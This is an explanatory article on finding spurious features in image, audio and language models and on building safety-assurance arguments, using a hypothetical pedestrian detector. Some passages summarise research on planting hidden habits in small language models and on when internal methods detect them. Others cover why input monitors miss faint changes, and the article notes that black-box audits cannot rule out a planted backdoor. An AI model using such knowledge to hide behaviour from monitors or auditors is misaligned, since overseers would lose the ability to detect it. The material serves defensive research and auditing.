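They also examined PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, with a classifier for COVID-19 on top. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every X-ray from the NIH correctly, but it gave false positives for 10 of the 25 negative X-rays (40%) from the other source. The heat maps showed that PubMedCLIP treated COVID-19 X-rays as similar because of text printed on them. Unlike the checks on source artefacts, this analysis didn't need a record of where each image came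 from.

### Planting a shortcut to test the explanations

These successes don't tell us how often explanations miss a shortcut. To find out, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts themselves. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. In each training set they added a signal to the images of one class only: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They measured how much a model relied on the signal as

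spurious score = P(the answer is class j with the signal | the answer is not class j without it)

where j is the class that had the signal in training. Models with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal. Models with scores below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal.

They then tested three kinds of explanation. Four methods produce heat maps. Another, TCAV, measures how much a concept affects the output, but the user has to supply the concept. The last ranks the training images by how much they influenced an answer.

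The heat maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the tester knew to look for it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But for normal models, which ignored the tag, the similarity was still between 0.46 and 0.61. A heat map that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. For the blurred background, both the heat maps and TCAV were unreliable, even when the tester knew about the blur.

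Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. Some participants knew that there might be a spurious signal, and the others did not. These are the median answers for the models that relied on one:

| Explanation shown | Participants who did not know about possible signals | Participants who knew |
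|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only TCAV led them to reject the model, and only when they knew what to look for. The influential training images also lowered the rating of normal models, from 4 to 3, among participants who didn't know about the signals, so some of the caution may have been unrelated to the shortcut.

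*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may work for unknown shortcuts after all. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as working. If explanations from a normal model and a flawed one differ measurably, they contain information about the flaw, but an engineer usually has only one model and no normal one to compare it with.

### Letting a program name the shortcut

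Some newer methods try to find the shortcut without a person guessing it first. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes tested one on sound recordings in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026). They trained classifiers on data in which one type of sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. To find what a classifier relied on, they silenced or masked short stretches of each recording and checked which ones changed the output. Six audio-language models described those stretches, and a language model picked out recurring concepts. A concept counted only if at least three of the six had produced it.

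| Sound to recognise, and its companion | Recall with the companion | Recall without it | Main concepts the program found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
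| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Recall here is the average of the recall for the target sound and the recall for everything else. Four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the program clearly identified it in three of them. It didn't report a clock for the dog classifier, which hadn't learned to use one. This is better than Adebayo's participants managed, because nobody told the program what to look for.

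Wind was the one sound the program failed to name clearly, and it caused the second-largest drop in recall. It is the most diffuse of these sounds, so it may be the closest to a blurred background or sensor noise. The program also produced some misleading concepts, such as "explosion" for applause, and an engineer who didn't know the answer would have had to investigate those too.

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) identify possible shortcuts mainly from a network's weights. They break an image classifier's internal activity into concepts and calculate how strongly each concept feeds into a class. They treat a concept as suspicious if it is strongly connected to the class but rarely appears in pictures of it. This method found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which both match shortcuts that earlier researchers had found.

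Their rule treats a concept as legitimate if it has a strong connection and appears often. For the example detector, the rule would count paving as legitimate, because most pedestrians in the photographs are standing on it. Chen and colleagues combined three image collections to make this less likely, but people and paving could appear together in all three.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these things. It takes the internal values x of the original network and rebuilds them from a much longer list of units z, most of which have to be zero for any given input:

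x̂ = Wz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|zᵢ|

W and b are learned numbers. The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most units at zero. Ideally, each unit then stands for one thing that a person can name by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that sparse autoencoders are well suited to finding shortcuts nobody has thought of. They accept that simpler methods often do better when the concept is already known, but those methods can't produce a list of unknown concepts. *BlueGlass* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder on the object detector Grounding DINO with a unit that responded strongly to hands. This suggests that the detector might sometimes use a hand as a shortcut for recognising an object, but doesn't demonstrate that it does.

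A sparse autoencoder can look successful while missing most of the features in the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Each type accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

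A test on a real language model compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which some key parts stayed random or close to random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model, while the ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. A high score on these measures is therefore poor evidence that the autoencoder's units correspond to anything the model uses.

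A rare shortcut is therefore likely to be missing from the list. A feature that never varies may be missing too, because the autoencoder can use b to store whatever all the images have in common, which adds nothing to the second part of the loss. If an engineer trained an autoencoder on Detector B's test images, it might well have no separate unit for the sensor noise.

Autoencoders can also mix features that vary together into the same unit, as they did in the artificial examples of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025). A unit that seems to stand for "person" could then partly represent paving.

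False alarms are also likely. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that among thousands of units, many will correlate with any label by chance. With 10,000 units and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 500 would do so.

Planted behaviour may also be easier to find than behaviour a model learns in ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to have one of three odd habits, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The training method still strongly affected how easily four internal methods could find the habit. Habits that came from a realistic change to the original training data were often harder to find than those added afterwards. Sparse autoencoders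 gave so little useful signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. The concern about planted behaviour applies less to Adebayo's and Bolaños's shortcuts, which were in the training data from the start.

### Language models that behave alike for different reasons

Internal evidence might also distinguish between models that pass the same test. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three open language models about climate change, vaccines and evolution. In some versions of each question, the user expressed doubt about the science. That doubt is an irrelevant feature because it shouldn't change the facts in the answer. An automatic judge graded the answers from 0 to 3. The grades hardly changed when the user expressed doubt, and all three models seemed equally robust.

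Cheon then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal values whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. Random guessing would be right half the time. Cheon also counted words that assert the scientific consensus and ran longer conversations in which the user became more and more sceptical.

| Model | Best accuracy of the probe | Change in assertive wording on climate | Change in assertiveness over five turns |
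|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | +0.119 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | +0.054 | −0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | +0.002 | +0.17 |

Cheon concludes that Mistral is robust only by accident, because it barely represents the user's doubt internally, whereas Qwen represents the doubt and still keeps its position. If so, Qwen's robustness should last longer. It carried over well from climate to vaccines, but in the longer conversations Qwen weakened the most, while Mistral became more assertive. The probe showed an internal difference between the models but didn't predict which one would weaken.

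The evidence about the cause is also thin, and all three models are small. The confidence interval for Mistral, 58% to 83%, implies only about 50 examples. A better probe might find a signal that this one missed. Cheon copied internal values from Llama's neutral runs into its sceptical ones. This restored the neutral behaviour in half of the cases, and in 83% of those where the behaviour had differed, but the effect wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.39).

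### From a suspicion to a confirmed dependence

In the convincing examples, researchers formed a suspicion from internal evidence and confirmed it by changing the input. Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto a Ferrari, and Kauffmann and colleagues changed the resizing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes the same distinction for sparse autoencoders, where a plausible set of features is not necessarily the set that the model uses.

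For the example detector, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect suspicions from grouped heat maps or another internal method, using images from as many cars and cities as possible.
2. Write each one as a prediction before testing it, such as "the detector will miss more people if we replace the paving with asphalt".
3. Change the feature in new photographs and compare the outputs in pairs, with a control edit.
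4. If nobody can edit the feature cleanly, change the activation instead. Replace the suspected units' values with their averages, and do the same to an equal number of randomly chosen active units.
5. Allow for the number of suspicions tested, and keep a record of those that failed.

An experiment on the Waterbirds pictures shows why step 4 includes random units. When Chen and colleagues replaced the units that seemed to respond to the background, accuracy on water birds in front of land rose from 48% to 71%. When they replaced the same number of random active units, accuracy fell to 22%, so the improvement came from the choice of units. They needed to know which training pictures had which background to choose those units, so the experiment confirmed a known shortcut rather than finding a new one.

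Many suspicions will fail at step 3. *UNMASK* (2026) automates a similar procedure for text classifiers, and in its sentiment test, the models exploited none of the patterns it had found in the data. Without step 3, a team could have spent weeks fixing problems that its model didn't have.

The engineer might notice that fine detail in empty parts of the image contributes to Detector B's output. That is enough reason to smooth the noise in a few hundred test images, or replace it with noise from another sensor, and count the pedestrians the detector no longer detects. If the heat maps show nothing unusual, she has learned very little, and sensor noise should stay on the list of features that need evidence.

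## Combining the evidence and judging whether it is enough

By this stage the manufacturer of the pedestrian detector might have a test score, several thousand pairs of edited photographs, results from held-out cars, a few proofs and many heat maps. These measure different things, so nobody can simply add them up, but someone still has to decide whether the car may drive.

### Four questions for each piece of evidence

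Burton and colleagues use a formula to state what a piece of evidence has to do. An evidence function E takes a sample S of inputs and returns a number, such as the share of tests passed. The team sets a target for that number and argues that

E(S) > target ⇒ P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) > required level

In words, a good enough result on the sample implies that the model keeps its safety contract often enough on all the inputs that the contract covers. The team has to defend the arrow, and Burton and colleagues turn that job into four questions:

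- Can the sample reveal the faults that would break the requirements?
- Does the measured number relate to performance in use?
- Is the sample representative of the inputs the model will meet?
- Can the team extrapolate the result to all inputs, even when nobody knows the root causes of the failures?

They answered these questions for test data and for one early method of proving robustness. The same questions work for the other kinds of evidence:

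| Evidence | Can it find the faults? | Does it relate to performance in use? | Is the sample representative? | Can the result be extrapolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test data | Common faults, but not reliance on a feature that never varies | Directly, if the camera and processing match the car's | It probably shares the biases of the training data | To inputs from the same distribution, within the limits of the sample size |
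| Paired changes to an input | Yes, for the feature that changes | Each violation is a real error, but the violation rate is not a road rate | It depends on the photographs and on how real the edits look | To similar values of the same feature |
| Held-out sources | Yes, for traces that differ between sources | Fairly closely, though the tested model had less training data | The number of sources matters, not the number of images | To new sources of the same kind |
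| Replay through the production chain | Yes, for differences that arise after the file was saved | Directly | As representative as the stored files | Only to that version of the hardware and software |
| Searches and proofs | Yes, for failures very close to the chosen images | Unclear | Only if someone draws the images at random | To similar images, for changes of that size |
| Internal evidence | Sometimes, including faults that no test input triggers | Weakly, until a changed input confirms the suspicion | It depends on the images used | No, because it produces suspicions and not rates |

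No row has an unqualified "yes" in every column. Test data do best on relevance, because a person the model misses in an ordinary street photograph is someone the car could have missed.

Choosing test data to find faults also makes it less representative. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case around a learned component. They want people outside the development team to collect the verification data with an "adversarial mindset" and to include more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases. That makes faults easier to find, but the model's score on this data no longer estimates how often it fails on the road.

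Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, go further and treat a falling score as a sign of good test data. They enlarged the test sets for a stop-sign recogniser and for a network that marks railway track. One of their methods looks for combinations of conditions that the existing images don't cover. Both models scored worse on the enlarged sets, which suggests that the new images exposed weaknesses. Wrong labels and impossible scenes would also lower a score, so someone has to check the failures before attributing the drop to better test data. It is simplest to keep two test sets, one sampled to match conditions on the road and one chosen to be hard, and never to average their scores.

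### Four categories of evidence, and the leap between them

Burton's later scheme sorts the material by its job in the argument:

1. Direct measurements of the failure rate, such as the result on a representative test set.
2. Evaluations of the model's insufficiencies, including its robustness and whether its errors come in runs.
3. Operation-time measures, which catch or soften errors while the system is running. Examples are a check that pedestrians don't jump about between images, a comparison with radar, and a lower speed in bad weather.
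4. Design-time measures, such as better training data, another type of model or a narrower operating environment.

A design-time measure proves little by itself. If the team adds 5,000 photographs of people on asphalt, it has reason to expect fewer misses there, but only a new measurement can show whether misses actually decreased.

Suppose the team has n measurements, E₁ to Eₙ, each with its own target, T₁ to Tₙ. Burton writes the overall inference roughly as

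(E₁ ≥ T₁ and … and Eₙ ≥ Tₙ) ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

where λ is the failure rate and AC, the acceptance criterion, is the smallest acceptable share of inputs on which the model keeps its guarantees. The letters "ind" mark the implication as inductive, and Burton calls the step a "leap of faith" that good evidence should make as small as possible.

The premises of this argument can all be true while its conclusion is false, so the step is not a deduction. Suppose the acceptance criterion is 99.9%, and Detector B meets its targets for test accuracy, walls, road surfaces and partly hidden people. Every premise is true, but B fails on at least 0.8% of road inputs because of sensor noise, so the conclusion is false. Adding a target for sensor noise would fix the argument for B, but the next detector may depend on another feature. To make the step a deduction, the team would have to add the premise that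 no other feature matters, which no test can establish.

Setting the targets also involves judgement. Nobody has a formula that converts "robust around 66% of images" into a failure rate on the road, so the team can't calculate how much robustness is enough. It can at least fix its thresholds before seeing the results, as the driverless-train project did. Researchers have also tried to assign a degree of confidence to each step and compute a total, but *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* points out that this requires reliable confidence values, which are themselves partly subjective.

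Burton also requires operation-time measures to detect a minimum share of the errors in each class. To see why each class needs its own minimum, suppose a detector fails on 1% of inputs because of glare and on another 0.8% because of sensor noise. A safeguard that catches 90% of both kinds of failure leaves a failure rate of 0.18%. One that catches 90% of the glare failures but none of the noise failures leaves 0.9%, and a trial that used only glare would not reveal the difference.

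### Planting defects to see whether the tests find them

Engineers can check by experiment whether their tests can find the faults. In mutation testing, they make small deliberate changes to a program, run the tests on each altered copy, and count how many copies fail at least one test. In fault injection, they introduce faults such as corrupted memory or dropped frames and observe how the system responds. Burton and colleagues suggested both methods in 2019 as possible complements to test data. The mutation study they cite concerned conventional safety-critical software, and the fault-injection work they cite concerned the chips that run neural networks, so a team looking for reliance on irrelevant features has to adapt these methods.

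For the pedestrian detector, one group could train 20 copies, each on data in which an irrelevant feature is correlated with pedestrians, such as a faint tint, a type of paving or a noise pattern. It would first confirm that each copy learned its shortcut, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their planted signals. A second group, which doesn't know what the first one planted, would then apply the whole set of checks to those copies and to 20 ordinary ones. The ordinary copies are needed to count false alarms, because the second group could find all 20 defective copies by declaring every model defective.

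Suppose the checks find 17 of the 20 planted defects, or 85%. Because the sample is small, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%, so the checks might miss more than a third of such defects or almost none. Even finding all 20 would give a lower limit of only 83%. Raising the lower limit to 95% would require training 72 defective detectors and finding the defect in every one.

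What the three misses have in common may be more useful than the percentage. If six of the planted defects were camera traces and all three misses were among them, the checks found only half of that type. The interval for 3 out of 6 is 12% to 88%, so the team can't estimate the rate precisely, but it knows to look more closely at camera traces.

The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many dependences the checks missed. Suppose the same checks found four real dependences in the actual detector. At a detection rate of 85%, the total would be about 4 / 0.85 ≈ 4.7, so the checks probably missed one or none. At 62%, the total would be about 6.5, so they would have missed two or three.

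This calculation assumes that real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, but they may well be harder. People plant the defects they can imagine, and they used the same ideas to list the features to check. A planted shortcut also tends to be strong and clean, because otherwise the model won't learn it reliably, whereas a real one may be weak and mixed with useful information. When Szablewski and colleagues planted habits in small language models, the more realistic ones were often harder to find, which supports this worry. A team can narrow the gap by planting defects in several ways, asking outsiders to invent some, and recreating failures that its cars have already had. It should still treat 85% as closer to a ceiling than to an average.

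### An argument for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the car's safety analysis requires the detector to find at least 97% of pedestrians, counted image by image, who are on city streets during the day, within 40 metres and at most half hidden. The numbers below are invented, but the structure resembles the patterns in AMLAS, where smaller claims support a larger one and evidence supports the smaller claims.

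**Claim: the detector finds at least 97% of the pedestrians covered by its safety contract.**

1. *The car respects the contract's assumptions.* A light sensor stops automated driving before dusk. The parts list fixes the camera model, and a check at each software update confirms the compression setting.
2. *The detector reaches 97% on ordinary street images.* It found 9,800 of 10,000 pedestrians in photographs that nobody had used to train or choose it. The 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 2.2%.
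3. *The listed irrelevant features don't matter much.* With new walls, the detector lost 5 more people in 1,000 than it did after the control edit. It missed 9 of 300 people in real photographs of bare asphalt. It did equally well with six different camera sensors.
4. *No unlisted feature matters much.* Models trained without one of the ten collection cars did well on that car's images. Grouped heat maps showed nothing odd, and the checks found 17 of 20 planted defects.
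5. *The detector works the same way in the production car.* Replaying the test files through the production hardware lost 12 pedestrians and gained 9.
6. *The manufacturer will notice later problems.* Each car has a monitor for unusual images and reports near misses.

This looks respectable. It has numbers at nearly every step, and it deals with all three kinds of irrelevant feature.

### Where an assessor would attack it

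An assessor might examine the 97% before looking at any evidence. As with Pai's no-entry signs, it matters whether the misses are scattered or come in runs. The top claim allows either, so the team has to add a limit on consecutive misses and go back to its test drives to measure them.

Another weak point in an argument like this one, according to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, is an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian. The paper suggests simplifying the requirement so that the system detects every obstacle, human or not. The team would then no longer have to decide whether someone in a carnival costume counts as a pedestrian, but the detection problem would be harder.

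The assessor next questions the sample size and learns that the 10,000 pedestrians come from only 100 drives. If each drive counts as a single observation, the evidence is 2 failures in 100, and the upper bound rises from 2.2% to about 6%, twice the 3% that the claim allows. In that worst case, the team would need the same failure rate over about 800 drives to lower the bound to 3%. If the misses are scattered across the drives, it would need far fewer.

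Small samples weaken the third claim too. Nine misses among 300 people on asphalt is a 3% miss rate, with an upper bound of about 5%. Six sensors all working well is consistent with problems in up to 39% of sensors (1 − 0.05^(1/6)), even if someone picked the six at random from production. If all six came from one batch, they provide almost no evidence about the next batch. The wall result is stronger because of its control edit, but the assessor would want to know who chose the new walls. If the developers did, they probably picked walls like those they had already considered.

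The evidence doesn't support the fourth claim as written. Clean heat maps are weak evidence, the ten cars may all have carried the same sensor, and the planted defects were ones that somebody thought of. The team can claim only that it searched in certain ways, that these searches find a known share of planted defects, and that they found nothing else. This narrower claim leaves a gap in the argument, which should be visible to readers. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes the standard way to handle such a gap, which is to give the grounds for believing the claim, identify the doubts that remain, and argue that those doubts are too small to cause concern. The last step is the hard one for the fourth claim.

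The replay result is convincing for what it covers, but replay can't test the lens, so the assessor would also ask for side-by-side photographs from both cameras.

A more radical assessor might say that the team is trying to prove the wrong thing. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. It favours trusting the learned component as little as possible and guarding it with simpler, conventionally engineered parts. In a car, one such part might be an emergency brake that uses radar and a few fixed rules. This approach avoids most of the problems with irrelevant features, provided that the simpler system can tell a child from a litter bin when it matters, or that braking for both is acceptable.

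### What to do when the evidence falls short

Retraining is the natural response to a known weakness like the asphalt, but the team must then repeat its tests, proofs and heat maps on the new weights.

Narrowing the permitted use often takes less work. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector in fog. The engineer increases the fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then compares that level with the thickest fog expected in normal operation. If the expected fog is thicker, the car shouldn't drive itself in fog that thick. The same approach works for the sensor, because the manufacturer can limit approval to the batches it has tested, but not for walls, which nobody can restrict.

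A second sensor helps when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose a camera misses 2% of pedestrians and a radar misses 5%. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same person 0.1% of the time. If the radar misses 30% of the people the camera misses, perhaps because both often miss someone half hidden by a parked van, the figure is 0.6%, six times as high. The team therefore needs to count joint failures, even though they are rare, rather than multiply the rates from separate reports. A radar will probably help when the camera's failures come from irrelevant features such as brickwork or compression settings, because these don't affect what it detects.

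A second sensor may also let the manufacturer relax the requirement on the camera. For some applications, though, Burton expects that no convincing argument will be possible without restricting the scenarios or accepting a system that is available less often.

Monitoring is the remaining option, and Paterson and colleagues distinguish two forms. Online monitoring checks the component as it runs, so that the system can switch to a backup. Offline monitoring looks for broader changes that cast doubt on the safety requirements themselves. They give an example of offline monitoring from a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Once doctors were using it, the developers found that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had missed this, so the developers had to reopen it.

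### Why a monitor for unusual inputs may notice nothing

An online monitor can flag an unusual image even if nobody has listed the feature that makes it unusual. It typically reduces each image to a set of numbers, measures how far those numbers are from the ones for the training images, and raises an alarm when the distance is too large. But this method can fail in several ways when the feature is irrelevant.

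The change may be too small for a monitor to detect. Faint sensor noise hardly alters an image, and a monitor sensitive enough to react to it would probably react to every shadow too. Hodge and colleagues describe a related problem, the "feature gap", in which two inputs can differ greatly in meaning while their measurable features, such as texture and shape, are similar.

The feature may also be ordinary. If the training photographs contain thousands of people and thousands of asphalt roads but never a person on asphalt, only the combination is new, and a monitor that summarises the whole image may not detect it.

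A monitor that reads the detector's internal values may also fail at the same time as the detector. When the noise pattern makes Detector B miss the woman at the kerb, B's internal values may resemble those for an empty pavement. Empty pavements are among the most common scenes in the training data, so the monitor would then classify the image as typical.

Many alarms will be for harmless images. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "unusual" and "unsafe" as the same thing, since a system can handle something new well. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags 1% of them raises about 360 false alarms an hour. The car can't brake for all of them, so the engineers will raise the alarm threshold, and the monitor will miss more of the faint changes.

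Even showing how well such a monitor works is hard. According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, this is because unusual inputs have no clear definition and real examples are rare. The team can test the monitor on artificial examples, but then it learns only how the monitor handles those.

A monitor can do much better when someone has already identified the feature to look for, such as sensor noise. The noise pattern may be invisible in one image, but it is the same in every image from a given sensor, so averaging a thousand images should reveal it. The manufacturer can run this check overnight for each car.

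### What standards and the law ask for

Four documents come up often in discussions of what a manufacturer has to show. They differ in force as much as in content:

| Document | What it asks for | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | A safety argument for each of six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it, with independent verification and monitoring | Voluntary method, first issued in 2021, with a journal version in 2025 |
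| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for AI in road vehicles, control of data, verification, and an assurance argument | Voluntary specification, published in December 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the life of a high-risk system | Law, but the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EASA's proposals | A description of the operating domain, control of data, and evidence that a model generalises and stays stable under small changes | Formal proposal of November 2025, with comments open until February 2026 |

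EASA is the European Union's aviation safety agency.

AMLAS is the most useful of these for building an argument because it provides patterns to fill in. To complete its verification pattern, the team must show that the test data can verify the intent of each requirement, that the test platform represents the real one, and that verification was independent of development. Its deployment pattern covers changes in hardware and software libraries, which is where many source artefacts come from. AMLAS doesn't set pass marks, so a team can complete every pattern with weak evidence.

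By contrast, Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets only a general requirement for robustness. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that a provider who breaches the applicable obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, yet the Act doesn't explain how to audit robustness. The article names adversarial examples as something a system may need protection from, but it doesn't mention backgrounds or camera traces, which have to fall under the general requirement.

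The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed some of its deadlines. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved back by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, while the obligations stayed the same. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who is critical of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, considers the changes largely cosmetic and thinks they mostly gave Brussels more time.

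Article 15 might never apply directly to the example detector. Article 2 of the Act exempts AI in type-approved vehicles and civil aircraft from most of the high-risk rules, and leaves the Commission to take those rules into account in each sector's regulations. The manufacturer would follow the vehicle approval rules, including the new global rules on automated driving, and would probably use ISO/PAS 8800 to organise its case. None of these documents specifies how many walls to test.

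### What auditors say they need

Owotogbe and colleagues tried to work out what any robustness audit should cover. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies, and extracted 43 requirements. Then they asked 128 practitioners and researchers to rate each one. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 41 of the 43 requirements met the study's threshold for strong support.

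Two of the requirements apply directly to irrelevant features. One requires the audit to define its scope, including the types of disturbance, the assumptions and the justified exclusions. A list of features with a written reason for each removal would meet this requirement. The other requires auditors to identify causes of failure such as shortcut learning, spurious correlations and unstable features "where relevant". An auditor could use that phrase to skip the work, because a shortcut won't seem relevant until someone has found it.

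Owotogbe and colleagues cite 52 studies for the requirement on scope but only seven for the requirement on shortcuts. They don't treat the number of studies as a measure of importance, but the difference suggests that research on audits has focused much less on finding out why a model is right than on defining what the audit covers.

Requirement 44 was added after two respondents pointed out that it was missing from the original list. Under it, auditors should identify the outside models, data and services that a system depends on, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. This applies to the manufacturer that buys its detector from a supplier it doesn't trust. An auditor who can only submit images to the detector and see the bounding boxes it returns cannot rule out a planted backdoor, and should state this in the report.

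High agreement is easy to get for requirements that sound sensible, and only 143 of the 1,720 people invited to the survey replied. More importantly, nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit, so the study can't show that following them would help auditors catch more defects. The planted-defect trial could test this by having half the auditors work from the list and half follow their usual procedure on the same 20 altered detectors.

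In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still see gaps between the assurance available for autonomous AI systems and the level expected of conventional safety-critical systems. They propose extending conventional assurance methods and combining the extensions in a single framework, which they expect "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps.
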